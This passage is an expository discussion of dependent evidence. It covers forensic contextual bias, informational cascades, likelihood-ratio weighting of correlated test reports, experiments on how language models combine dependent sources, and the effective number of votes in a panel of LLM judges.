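They conclude that the requirement doesn't hold in every case. They illustrate the problem with a causal diagram. The suspect's presence at the crime scene is at the top, with arrows to two kinds of trace, DNA and fingerprints. Each trace has an arrow to its laboratory result, and each result has an arrow to the verdict. Without borrowing, the DNA result has one route to the verdict. A dashed arrow from the DNA result to the fingerprint result shows that the fingerprint examiner used the DNA result, which gives it a second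 route to the verdict through her report.

The second premise, that DNA analysis is generally more reliable than fingerprint analysis, means the examiner would be ignoring the better of her two sources. A defender of the requirement therefore can't dismiss her case as one where someone leaves out defective evidence, as people often do with results from an unreliable study.

The fifth premise is more open to dispute. Sikorski and Gebharter support it by appealing to a consensus among forensic scientists that examiners should use only *task-relevant* information, meaning information that changes how probable the features of a trace are if the suspect left it, or if someone else did. The surface a fingerprint was left on is task-relevant because it can distort the print, but a confession or a DNA result is not. Lee Curley and colleagues, who had defended the use of wider information, objected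 in a *Reply* to their critics that the American subcommittee behind this definition had not been unanimous, and that it was wrong to imply worldwide adoption. Sikorski and Gebharter also acknowledge that nobody has tested how task-irrelevant information affects real verdicts, and that doing so may be impossible.

The premise doesn't really need a consensus, though. The running example shows that using an earlier result can make a tester more reliable but leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the decision-maker knows exactly what happened. If the tester's job is to help with that decision, she has good reason to report only her own reading.

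### Clinical trials

Sikorski and Gebharter expect the objection that courts are a special case. They reply with the example of a scientist who knows the results of earlier studies and runs a randomized trial to test whether a substance is toxic. She can't enter those results as data, since a trial compares the groups of participants it has recruited. But she could let them guide her design, such as whom she recruits or which outcome she measures. The new trial might then repeat a flaw in an earlier study and be more likely to support that study's result.

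They admit that this example is less clear than the forensic one, and it also combines different problems. A scientist who counts patients from an old trial as part of a new one does much the same as the examiner who borrows from the DNA result, because anyone who later combines the two trials will count those patients twice. If she only copies the old design, she doesn't borrow any results, but both trials may go wrong for the same reason. Earlier results can also improve a design by suggesting a harm that the first trial couldn't detect. The example makes it plausible that the problem arises outside the courts, wherever someone combines the conclusions of several procedures, but it doesn't support a general ban on using earlier results to plan new studies.

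### Whose inference is it?

An obvious objection to the counterexample is that the examiner is asking whether the suspect left the print, while the judge is asking whether the suspect is guilty. Sikorski and Gebharter agree. They see nothing wrong with the examiner using the DNA result if her work is considered in isolation, and say the trouble starts when her conclusion becomes evidence for the judge. Their revised principles apply only to people who follow a well-defined procedure, and limit them to the information that the procedure is meant to take in. Sikorski and Gebharter say the judge should go on using all the evidence, because no such procedure exists for deciding guilt.

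This leaves room to defend the requirement, because what the examiner believes can differ from what she reports. Given everything she knows, she may believe the suspect probably left the print but still report that her comparison was inconclusive. Similarly, if A passes a model and B's reading is "fault", B's tester should believe the model is 79.4% likely to be sound but report "fault" as B's result. Both reports are compatible with the requirement if it is a rule about belief.

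Double counting isn't an objection to the requirement either. A developer who has been told that B's tester copied A violates the requirement if she still multiplies 9 by 9, because she is leaving out relevant evidence that she has. If she hasn't been told, her problem is that she has too little evidence. The requirement doesn't cover the lost reading, because it applies only to evidence a person has, and the developer never received that reading.

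Sikorski and Gebharter could answer that their formulation concerns inferences, and that the examiner's official conclusion is an inference about who left the print. If the requirement applies to official conclusions, she would have to use the DNA result to satisfy it, and their counterexample succeeds. Scientists often do treat the requirement as a rule of method that covers such conclusions. So the argument refutes the idea that every expert's conclusion should rest on everything the expert knows, but it doesn't show that anyone should believe a hypothesis on only part of their evidence.

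The ban on using the DNA result could be *epistemic*, concerning what the examiner has reason to believe, or *practical*, concerning what she has reason to do. Sikorski and Gebharter don't use these labels, but they justify the ban on the grounds that using the result would make her conclusion less useful to the court. That gives her a reason to report in a certain way but no reason to doubt that the suspect left the print, so for her the ban is practical. Its purpose is still epistemic, because the court is trying to find out what happened. A refusal to use data from unethical experiments is different, because it would be justified even if the data led everyone closer to the truth.

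Keeping belief and report separate may be difficult. Thompson's 2011 article describes an experiment in which people compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right. When asked, they denied that position had influenced them and talked about the quality of the socks. An examiner who has seen the DNA result may likewise be unable to tell what she would have concluded without it. This is a practical reason to withhold the result until she has recorded her reading. Withholding it doesn't conflict with the requirement, since she can't ignore evidence she doesn't yet have.

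Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) describe six ways in which an extra piece of information can be causally connected to a case, and ask whether a judge would count it twice if the examiner had also used it. A judge who treats the information and the examiner's conclusion as independent counts it twice in all six, while a judge who takes the causal structure into account does so in only some. They find that even the second judge double-counts a DNA result from other traces on the murder weapon, but she doesn't double-count another expert's analysis of the same fingerprint. Once she has a conclusion about who left the print, a further analysis of that print has no additional bearing on guilt, so she can set it aside. They add that the examiner may well be better than the judge at combining the two analyses.

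The finding about DNA from other traces depends on how they model the judge. Their 2025 diagram has an arrow from the DNA result to the fingerprint report, but the 2026 diagrams leave out the corresponding arrow. A judge who included it would compare the probability of the examiner's report given the suspect's guilt and the DNA result with its probability given his innocence and the DNA result. If the examiner had copied the DNA result, the two probabilities would be equal, so the report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge would count the DNA once.

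Their finding about a second analysis of the same print is correct about double counting. Tests A and B are in a similar position, because both check directly for the same fault. A developer who relies on B's report and sets A's aside won't count A twice. But if B's tester has copied A's verdict, the developer still gets 0 instead of 0.09.

This finding is also a problem for the original counterexample. In that example, the DNA comes from the fingerprint itself, so the DNA result is evidence about who left the print, much like a second analysis of it. By the later article's reasoning, a judge who understood this would not count the DNA twice, and the examiner could use it. The objection to her using it would then have to rest on the lost reading, or on the likelihood that real judges and jurors don't know how she reached her conclusion.

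## How a series of informed tests can be less accurate than separate ones

In the two-test example, B's tester copied A because A was the stronger test. When several tests are equally strong, a tester has no reason to prefer one earlier report to her own reading, but she has reason to defer to two that agree. In a long series, most of the later readings can then have no effect on what the testers report, even though every tester reasons correctly and no report is less accurate than a blind one.

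### Five equally good tests

Suppose that a model has a fault with probability 0.5 and that five testers examine it. Each tester's reading is right 70% of the time, whether or not the fault is there, and the readings are conditionally independent. If all five are blind and report their readings, the majority is right whenever at least three readings are right, which has the probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

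Nobody could do better than 83.7% with these readings, because the majority verdict is also the one that the evidence supports best.

Now suppose the testers work in turn. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the readings behind them, and reports whichever verdict the earlier verdicts and her own reading together better support. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she reports her own reading. Every tester knows that the others follow the same rule.

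The first tester has only her own reading, so her report is right 70% of the time. The second tester's reading either agrees with the first report or exactly balances it, so she also reports her own reading and is right 70% of the time. Both are right in 49% of cases, both are wrong in 9%, and they disagree in the remaining 42%.

If the first two testers agree, their reports multiply the odds in favor of their verdict by (7/3)² = 49/9. A contrary reading from the third tester divides those odds by 7/3, which leaves odds of 7/3, or a probability of 70%, in favor of the earlier verdict. She therefore repeats that verdict whatever her own reading is. If the first two disagree, their reports cancel out and she reports her own reading. The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and disagree with probability 0.42, so her report is right with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 78.4%.

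The fourth tester also follows the first two if they agreed. If they disagreed, she has only one informative report to go on, as the second tester did, so she reports her own reading. Her report is also right 78.4% of the time. After four reports, one side leads by at least two in 82.4% of cases. The leading side is right in 69.6% of all cases and wrong in 12.8%. The fifth tester follows any such lead and uses her own reading in the 17.6% of cases where the reports are tied. She is right 81.9% of the time.

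The majority of the five reports always matches the fifth report, so it is also right only 81.9% of the time. The individual reports are more accurate on average than blind ones (75.7% versus 70%), but their majority is less accurate than the majority of five blind reports.

The two procedures give different verdicts for only 2 of the 32 possible patterns of right and wrong readings. In one, which happens 3.1% of the time, the first two readings are wrong and the other three are right. Blind testers would outvote the two wrong readings, but informed testers repeat them. In the other, the first two readings are right and the other three are wrong. The informed series does better in this case, but it happens only 1.3% of the time, because three wrong readings out of five are less likely than three right ones.

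| Number of tests | Majority of blind tests is right | Majority of informed series is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |

With three tests, the series is as accurate as a blind majority, since two agreeing readings would decide a majority of three anyway. With more tests, the blind majority approaches 100% accuracy, while the series levels off at about 84.5%, however many tests are added. If the testers are taken in successive pairs, a pair that disagrees leaves the evidence balanced, and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair that agrees settles every later report, and that pair is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

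Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict when testers know the earlier results. Five blind testers are unanimous 17% of the time, and their verdict is then 98.6% likely to be correct. Five informed testers are unanimous 58% of the time, but their verdict is then only 84.5% likely to be correct, the same as when two blind testers agree. The five informed tests carry as much information as two independent tests, so the effective number of tests is two.

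Under the earlier payoffs, the developer needs 93.75% confidence to release a model. With five blind tests, she releases the models that pass all five and gains an average of 0.066 per model tested. With the informed series, she should hold every model, which gains her nothing. If she mistakes the informed reports for blind ones, she releases every model with five passes and loses an average of 0.43 per model tested.

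### Information cascades

Economists have studied this process since the early 1990s. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) say that an *informational cascade* occurs when it is best for someone who has seen what others did to follow them, whatever her own information. One of their examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who can't judge its quality perfectly and learns that another journal has rejected it has some reason to reject it too. After two rejections, a third referee has even more reason.

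In their simplest model, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something whose value is equally likely to be high or low. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the decisions of everyone before her but not their signals. This is the series of tests above with one change, which is that a person who faces an exact balance tosses a coin. The probability that the group ends up in the right cascade is then

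p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7 this is 75.3%, compared with 84.5% when people settle ties by their own signals. A coin toss loses information the next person could have used. If the second person agrees with the first, the third can't tell whether the second followed her own signal or the coin, but the two matching decisions are still enough to make the third follow.

Better signals make the right cascade more likely and make a cascade start sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when signals are barely better than a coin toss, the chance of no cascade after ten people is below 0.1%. They also prove that cascades arise with any finite number of possible values and signals, as long as every signal could occur whatever the true value is. At some point a person's decision stops depending on her signal. The next person learns nothing new from that decision, so she is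 in the same position and makes the same decision, as does everyone after her.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result: people who each make the best use of others' decisions end up copying them instead of using their own information, and the outcome is inefficient.

A cascade can be long and still rest on little evidence. In the series of 70% tests, a thousand matching reports favor their verdict by odds of only 49 to 9, or 5.4 to 1. If someone then runs test A from the earlier example, whose likelihood ratio is 9, and gets the opposite result, she should overrule all thousand. The next tester will then report her own reading, because the evidence is close to balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions that look established can change suddenly.

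### When cascades do not form

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a later review by the same three economists and a fourth, notes that learning from other people can also combine their information efficiently. Whether it does depends largely on what each person can see of the others' evidence and how strong a single piece of evidence can be.

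Suppose first that later testers can see the earlier readings. The 1992 article compares this arrangement with one where people see only earlier decisions. People behave identically in both until the point where a cascade would start if they saw only decisions. After that, a person who can see the earlier signals may still decide against her own, but her signal joins the common record, so a long enough run of contrary signals will change the group's decision.

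Cascades also depend on coarse reports. A tester who must answer "fault" or "no fault" gives the same answer at 70% confidence as at 93%, so her answer doesn't reveal her own reading. Chari and Kehoe (2002) discuss the same point for investors in *On the Robustness of Herds*. In the basic model, herds disappear if people choose how much to invest instead of only whether to invest. They argue that herds return once investors can also choose when to act. A laboratory that fixes the order of its tests avoids that complication.

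Finally, cascades happen only if there is a limit on how strong a reading can be. A tester follows the earlier reports when their combined odds outweigh her own reading. If readings can be arbitrarily strong in both directions, some possible reading would outweigh the earlier reports, however strong their combined odds. Even a report that agrees with the others then adds a little information, because it shows that its tester did not get such a reading. The combined evidence can therefore keep moving toward certainty, though slowly, because readings strong enough to outweigh large combined odds are rare.

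Strong readings must be possible in both directions for a series to reliably correct its errors. Suppose audits of faulty models occasionally turn up proof of a fault, such as a hidden instruction to deceive users. A series that has wrongly settled on "no fault" will then eventually correct itself. But if no audit can prove that a model is sound, a series that has wrongly settled on "fault" may never recover.

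### A simulated criminal case

The testers so far have given the earlier reports exactly the weight they deserve, but real examiners may give them too much. In 2004 the FBI wrongly attributed a fingerprint from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) reports that the US Office of the Inspector General found that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification.

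*A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) models how such influence might build up over a case. It treats a bias as an extra factor by which an analyst wrongly multiplies the odds that a suspect left a trace. For example, if an analyst thinks a trait is twice as common among people who leave traces as it really is, they will double the odds for every suspect with that trait.

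An analyst may also fill the gaps in a poor fingerprint with details from the suspect's. In one illustration, prints from two different sources share five features, three of them visible. An analyst who fills the gaps this way counts eight shared features.

The simulation compares a *bias cascade* with a *bias snowball*. In a bias cascade, all the analysts receive irrelevant information about the suspect but don't learn each other's conclusions. In a bias snowball, each analyst also learns the conclusions of the analysts before her. Despite the names, the bias snowball is more like an informational cascade than the bias cascade is.

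A simulated case has ten suspects, and 15% of people have a trait unrelated to who left the traces. Five analysts each examine one piece of evidence, which matches a suspect with probability 0.5 if the suspect is its source and 0.25 if not. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a non-match a ratio of 2/3. Cuellar and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with the following biases.

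| Source of bias | Factor applied to the odds |
|---|---|
| The suspect's trait | 2 if the suspect has it, 0.82 if not |
| Filling gaps in the evidence | 1, plus the share of data missing, plus 0.5 if the suspect has the trait |
| Earlier conclusions (snowball only) | 1, plus the number of earlier analysts whose odds favored a match |

The paper plots the results and concludes that once bias has spread in either way, it is impossible to recover an unbiased estimate.

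Under these settings, the first two biases multiply each analyst's odds by 2 × 1.5 = 3 for a suspect who has the trait and no missing data. A non-match then gets a ratio of 2, which is the correct ratio for a match. Suppose none of the five pieces of evidence matches this suspect. A court that starts from odds of 1 to 10 and multiplies them by the five biased ratios will arrive at odds of 3.2 to 1 that he is guilty, when the correct odds are about 1 to 76. In a snowball where every analyst's odds favor a match, earlier conclusions inflate the total by a further factor of 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120.

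The 2021 abstract says that even minor early biases lead to large ones in the verdict. The published version, *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias* (2022), softens this to "can lead". But a bias that triples the odds at every step is not minor, and Cuellar and colleagues did not measure these factors. The closest they come is an experiment in which four of five fingerprint examiners changed an earlier conclusion after hearing misleading information about the case. Cuellar and colleagues suggest factors, averaging 1.7, that could plausibly account for this. Even a factor of 1.7 would inflate the odds 14-fold over five analysts.

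The simulation shows how biases of a given size multiply when a court treats the reports as independent and unbiased, but not how large those biases are in real cases. In the simulation, keeping analysts' conclusions from each other would remove the factor of 120, but the factor of 3 for each analyst would remain as long as they all knew about the suspect's trait.

### Keeping the readings

If the testers reason correctly, the lost accuracy is easy to restore in principle, because they have the readings and only left them out of their reports. Suppose a model is sound, and the first two of five testers misread it while the other three read it correctly. The table compares three things the testers could pass on.

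| Tester | Reading | Verdict | Probability of a fault, given everything she knows | Likelihood ratio of her own reading for "fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fault | fault | 70% | 7/3 |
| 2 | fault | fault | 84.5% | 7/3 |
| 3 | no fault | fault | 70% | 3/7 |
| 4 | no fault | fault | 50% | 3/7 |
| 5 | no fault | fault | 30% | 3/7 |

If the testers pass on only verdicts, the decision-maker sees five reports of a fault. If they pass on probabilities instead, each tester can update the previous figure with her own reading, so the last figure, a 70% probability that the model is sound, reflects all five readings. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives the same answer, and both methods are right 83.7% of the time over all possible readings, as with blind tests.

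As in the two-test example, the decision-maker must not treat these probabilities as separate contributions. If she multiplies the corresponding odds, she will be 92.7% confident of a fault, even though the evidence favors "no fault".

Rounding can bring cascades back. If testers round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, then once one verdict leads by five readings, the next tester reports 100% whatever their own reading is, and later readings again stop affecting the reports. But this happens only once the evidence makes that verdict 98.6% likely to be right, so about 1.4% of long series settle on the wrong verdict, compared with 15.5% when testers pass on only verdicts.

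Each tester can also record her reading before seeing any earlier report. The decision-maker then has the same five readings as in the blind case, and the tester can still add an informed opinion afterwards. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes a forensic version, in which a case manager handles the background information and examiners don't see it until they have reached their conclusions.

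In the calculation, recording each reading before seeing the earlier reports works as well as passing on likelihood ratios. In practice, likelihood ratios restore the lost accuracy only if a tester who has seen the earlier reports can still judge her own evidence separately. Recording readings first avoids that requirement, but is difficult for tests that a tester can't interpret properly without other information.

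### Did the testers use too much evidence?

Individually, the testers would have been less accurate if they had ignored some of their evidence. Taking the earlier reports into account raises the accuracy of the third and fourth testers from 70% to 78.4%, and that of the fifth to 81.9%. We would expect this from Good's theorem, which compares what one person can achieve with and without a piece of evidence.

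The group figures of 83.7% and 81.9% don't provide that comparison, because they belong to decision-makers with different evidence. One has five readings, and the other has five reports that leave some readings out. Neither would gain by ignoring any of her evidence.

The example adds a reason not to have each tester report the verdict best supported by everything she knows. Such reports deprive later testers, as well as the decision-maker, of information.

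Seeing earlier results can also make readings more accurate, because context can help a tester interpret an unclear result. The calculation assumes no such gain, so it doesn't show that testers should never see earlier results. If each of the five readings were right 71.4% of the time instead of 70%, and the readings remained conditionally independent, the informed series would match the five blind tests. A longer series needs a much larger gain. To match 21 blind tests, the readings in an informed series would have to be right about 86% of the time.

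## How much a dependent result should count

A decision-maker often can't repeat the tests blind and has only reports from testers who knew earlier results. She would double-count evidence if she treated those reports as independent, but discarding them would lose whatever they add. She can use probability theory to calculate the correct weight if she knows how likely each later report was under each hypothesis.

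### Weighing the second result in light of the first

Suppose test A gives result a and test B then gives result b. For a hypothesis H,

likelihood ratio of a and b together = [P(a | H) / P(a | not H)] × [P(b | H, a) / P(b | not H, a)]

The first bracket is A's likelihood ratio. The second compares the probability of b under the two hypotheses, given that A produced a. If the results are conditionally independent, the second bracket is B's own likelihood ratio. A third result adds a bracket conditioned on both earlier results. This *chain rule* follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every kind of dependence. The total is also the same whichever test comes first in the calculation.

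In the running example, suppose B's tester copies A's verdict in a random 60% of cases and otherwise reports her own reading, which is right 70% of the time. A has reported a fault. If the model is faulty, the probability that B's tester also reports a fault is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If the model is sound, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

| B's report after A reports a fault | Probability if the model is faulty | Probability if it is sound | Likelihood ratio for "fault" | Probability of a fault, given both reports |
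|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 91.7% |
| no fault | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 79.4% |

B's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, compared with 2.33 for a blind test. Her disagreement has a ratio of 3/7, or 0.43, the same as in a blind test, because a report that contradicts A can't be a copy of A. Copying does make disagreement less frequent, reducing it from 34% of cases to 13.6%.

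As with full copying, B's overall accuracy is a poor guide for someone who already has A's result. B's reports are right 82% of the time, but a decision-maker who weights them by that figure will be 97.6% confident of a fault after two positive reports, when the correct confidence is 91.7%.

If the tester copies in a share c of cases, her agreement is worth (0.7 + 0.3c)/(0.3 + 0.7c). This value falls quickly at first as c rises. A developer who has a pass from A and needs 93.75% confidence to release a model needs B's pass to be worth at least 1.67. B's pass is therefore enough only if B's tester copies in at most 23% of cases.

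Copying also removes more information than its frequency suggests. On average, a blind B adds 0.34 to the weight of evidence for the truth (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). With 60% copying, B adds 0.08, less than a quarter as much, even though 40% of the reports are the tester's own readings. The decision-maker can't tell which of the agreeing reports were copied. If the tester marked them, the average would be 0.14.

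### Why some dissent deserves extra weight

The tester above copies at random, whatever her own reading shows. A more careful tester for B might report A's verdict unless she has a strong reading against it. Suppose that of every 100 readings from B, 20 are strong and 19 of those are right, while 80 are weak and 51 of those are right, so the total is still 70 right out of 100.

After A reports a fault, she dissents 1% of the time if the model is faulty and 19% of the time if it is sound. Her dissent multiplies the odds of a fault by 1/19, which turns A's odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a fault into 19 to 9 against. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.81 = 1.22, the same as for the tester who copies at random. Her dissent should overturn A's result, but the random copier's is too weak to do so, which shows that two testers whose agreement is equally weak evidence can differ greatly in how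 much their dissent should count.

More generally, if a tester reports whichever verdict all her evidence better supports, and the hypothesis starts at even odds, her dissent always outweighs the earlier results she knew about, because she would not have dissented otherwise. But her dissent is worth less than her reading if she sometimes contradicts A to look independent or because she distrusts the person who ran it.

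The careful tester dissents in only 2.8% of cases, but following her in those cases raises the accuracy of the combined verdict from 90% to 91%, while a blind B's verdict leaves it at 90%. The blind test is still better for the developer's release decision, because two passes justify 95.5% confidence when B is blind and only 91.7% when B's tester is the careful one. The developer could have both advantages if B's tester reported her reading and its strength.

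### When dependence adds information

Psychologists have found similar advantages in cases where one expert reads another's report. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, who examine a crashed plane for signs of sabotage. Sabotage is 50% likely at the outset, and each investigator working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. The example assumes that this lowers her error rate to 10% if Campbell was right and raises it to 40% if Campbell was wrong.

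| What the decision-maker has heard | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | If Bailey had read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey: sabotage, Campbell: no sabotage | 50% | 60% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |

Dependence weakens the evidence when the reports agree, but it strengthens the case for Bailey's verdict when only her report has arrived or when the two conflict. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) support this with a mathematical proof and examples in *Dependencies in evidential reports*. They argue that people who treat dependence as mere redundancy have confused the connection between the sources with the particular pattern of reports that came out.

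The chain rule shows where the advantage comes from. Let e be Bailey's error rate when she works alone, g her error rate after reading a correct report, and m her error rate after reading a mistaken one. If she contradicts Campbell, her report has a likelihood ratio of (1 − m)/g, which in the example is 0.6/0.1 = 6. If she had worked alone, the ratio would have been (1 − e)/e, or 0.8/0.2 = 4. Bailey would probably have been persuaded if Campbell had been right, so her disagreement is evidence that Campbell was wrong. If she agrees, the ratio is (1 − g)/m, or 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which is lower than the 4 for working alone.

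Random copying reduces g and 1 − m by the same factor, so it doesn't change how informative dissent is. Dependence makes dissent more informative only if the tester resists mistaken reports better than a random copier who follows correct reports equally often.

The example is persuasive partly because of the error rates it assumes. If both investigators work alone and report only a verdict, no way of combining their verdicts is right more than 80% of the time. If Bailey has read Campbell's report, her verdict is right 84% of the time. The extra accuracy must come from something her verdict would not have reflected had she worked alone, such as the strength of her evidence or a clue in Campbell's report about where to look. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the right way to adjust a dependent source's error rates was an open question.

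They asked 200 American participants to estimate these rates. The median answers were 15% after a correct report and 36% after a mistaken one, which would make Bailey's dissent worth 4.3, barely more than if she had worked alone. The participants also judged which version gave more support for sabotage. When the reports conflicted, their judgments matched what their own estimates implied only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A decision-maker who relies on intuition is therefore likely to miss these cases even if she has a reasonable idea of how the testers influence each other.

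### Several reports from one source

Reports can also be dependent because they rest on the same evidence, even if no tester has seen another's verdict. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine two friends who both predict a storm. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and we can infer from the paper's numbers that each friend passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. The two predictions make a storm 82% likely if the friends heard separate forecasts, but only 76% likely if they heard the same one.

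When both friends heard the same forecast, the second prediction still adds some evidence, because it makes it more likely that Alex repeated the forecast correctly. But however many friends repeat that forecast, they can't make the storm more than 80% likely, because the forecast is only 80% reliable. In the experiments reported in *Shared Evidence*, people without special training failed to account for this kind of sharing when they revised their beliefs.

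An obvious remedy is to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on language models, using an artificial problem whose correct answer can be calculated exactly. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. A report can be wrong because its source is wrong, which affects all three of that source's reports, or because the report itself misstates the source's answer. They shifted errors between these two causes to vary the correlation between reports from the same source while keeping each report's accuracy at 65%.

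| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Likelihood ratio of the three together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 6.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 2.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.86 |

Most of the loss comes early. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as an independent one, and the third adds less than a fifth. But if the three reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report at any correlation below 1. Suppose the source is right with probability s and each report reverses its answer with probability e. A split in favor of the truth then has a probability proportional to e(1 − e) × [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e], where the bracketed part is the accuracy of a single report. The factor e(1 − e) is the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so it cancels from the odds.

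Counting dependent reports as one is exact when they are copies and too cautious otherwise. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the correct probability and the one given by each of several rules.

| Correlation | Count every report as independent | Keep each source's earliest report | Give each source one vote, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
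| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation is 0.3, keeping only the earliest report does worse than ignoring the dependence. The majority vote does better than keeping only the earliest report at every correlation below 1, because it uses all three reports to work out what the source holds.

The experiment gave four commercial models 2,976 sets of reports, along with the accuracy, the correlation and the way the reports arose. It then repeated each problem with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability without the instruction. When given it, they followed it perfectly, so their answers had the rule's full error. At zero correlation, this raised their average squared error by 0.044, about a third of the error that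 even a perfect reasoner can't avoid when predicting the hidden fact.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every correlation. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent and increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability. The instruction moved Luna's answers somewhat away from that probability and reduced its error by 0.014 at zero correlation, though Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases.

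Telling a model to "count each source once" thus helps when the rule is better than the model's previous way of combining reports, and hurts when it is worse. Checking that the model followed the rule isn't enough to tell whether the rule helped. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the models that copies add nothing and warned them against counting related reports either too much or too little. This note never raised the average error by more than 0.0002, but it corrected Haiku's overcounting less than the strict rule did.

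These results come from problems whose prompts gave all the relevant numbers. A follow-up experiment on 998 problems replaced the numerical degree of dependence with a verbal description. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it every time with the numbers. Real evaluators rarely have those numbers, so the near-perfect performance is weak evidence of how well such models would judge dependence for themselves.

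### The effective number of tests

When many tests are involved, the chain rule needs more information than anyone is likely to have. Nine tests with two possible results can produce 512 patterns, so applying the rule without further assumptions requires 511 probabilities under each hypothesis. Statisticians often summarize the dependence in a single figure instead, the *effective number of tests*:

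k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If k tests each have error variance v, and the average correlation between the errors of two tests is r, then the average of their results has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent results has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of tests, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r). This equals k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As k grows, it approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.25 no number of tests can count for more than four independent ones.

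For the three agreeing reports in the artificial problem, the formula gives 1.875 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, a little above the exact values of 1.702 and 1.274. It matches the exact values at correlations of 0 and 1. It errs between them because it describes averages of measurements, and correlation affects evidence differently when the reports are yes-or-no.

A single effective number of tests also treats agreement and dissent alike. The careful tester contradicts A only on strong readings, so her rare dissent is enough to overturn A's result. But the correlation between her errors and A's is 0.84, which gives 1.09 effective tests, as if she added almost nothing. The effective number is most useful as a warning that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

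### Nine AI judges with two effective votes

Kohli applied the formula to the panel described earlier, nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair of sentences, the judges decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli recorded a 1 when a judge disagreed with the human annotators' majority answer and a 0 when it agreed, then measured the correlation between the two judges' records for each of the 36 pairs of judges.

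The average correlation between pairs of judges was r = 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16. The first five judges alone would provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide only 2.6.

Kohli also simulated the panel, accounting for item difficulty, with each judge keeping its own error rates but making errors independently of the others. The simulated panel's majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel's majority. The gap appears at almost every level of agreement among the judges.

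| Votes for the two leading answers | Items | Majority was right | Expected if the judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The figure for unanimous verdicts fits an effective number of about two judges. The judges were individually right about 68% of the time. If two such judges worked independently and split their errors evenly between the two wrong answers, they would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed.

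Using judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

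The best single judge on these items, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time, almost the same as the panel. On the three other datasets Kohli tried, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. An evaluator still has reason to use a panel, because she can identify the best judge only by checking the judges against known answers, and on the main dataset the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge.

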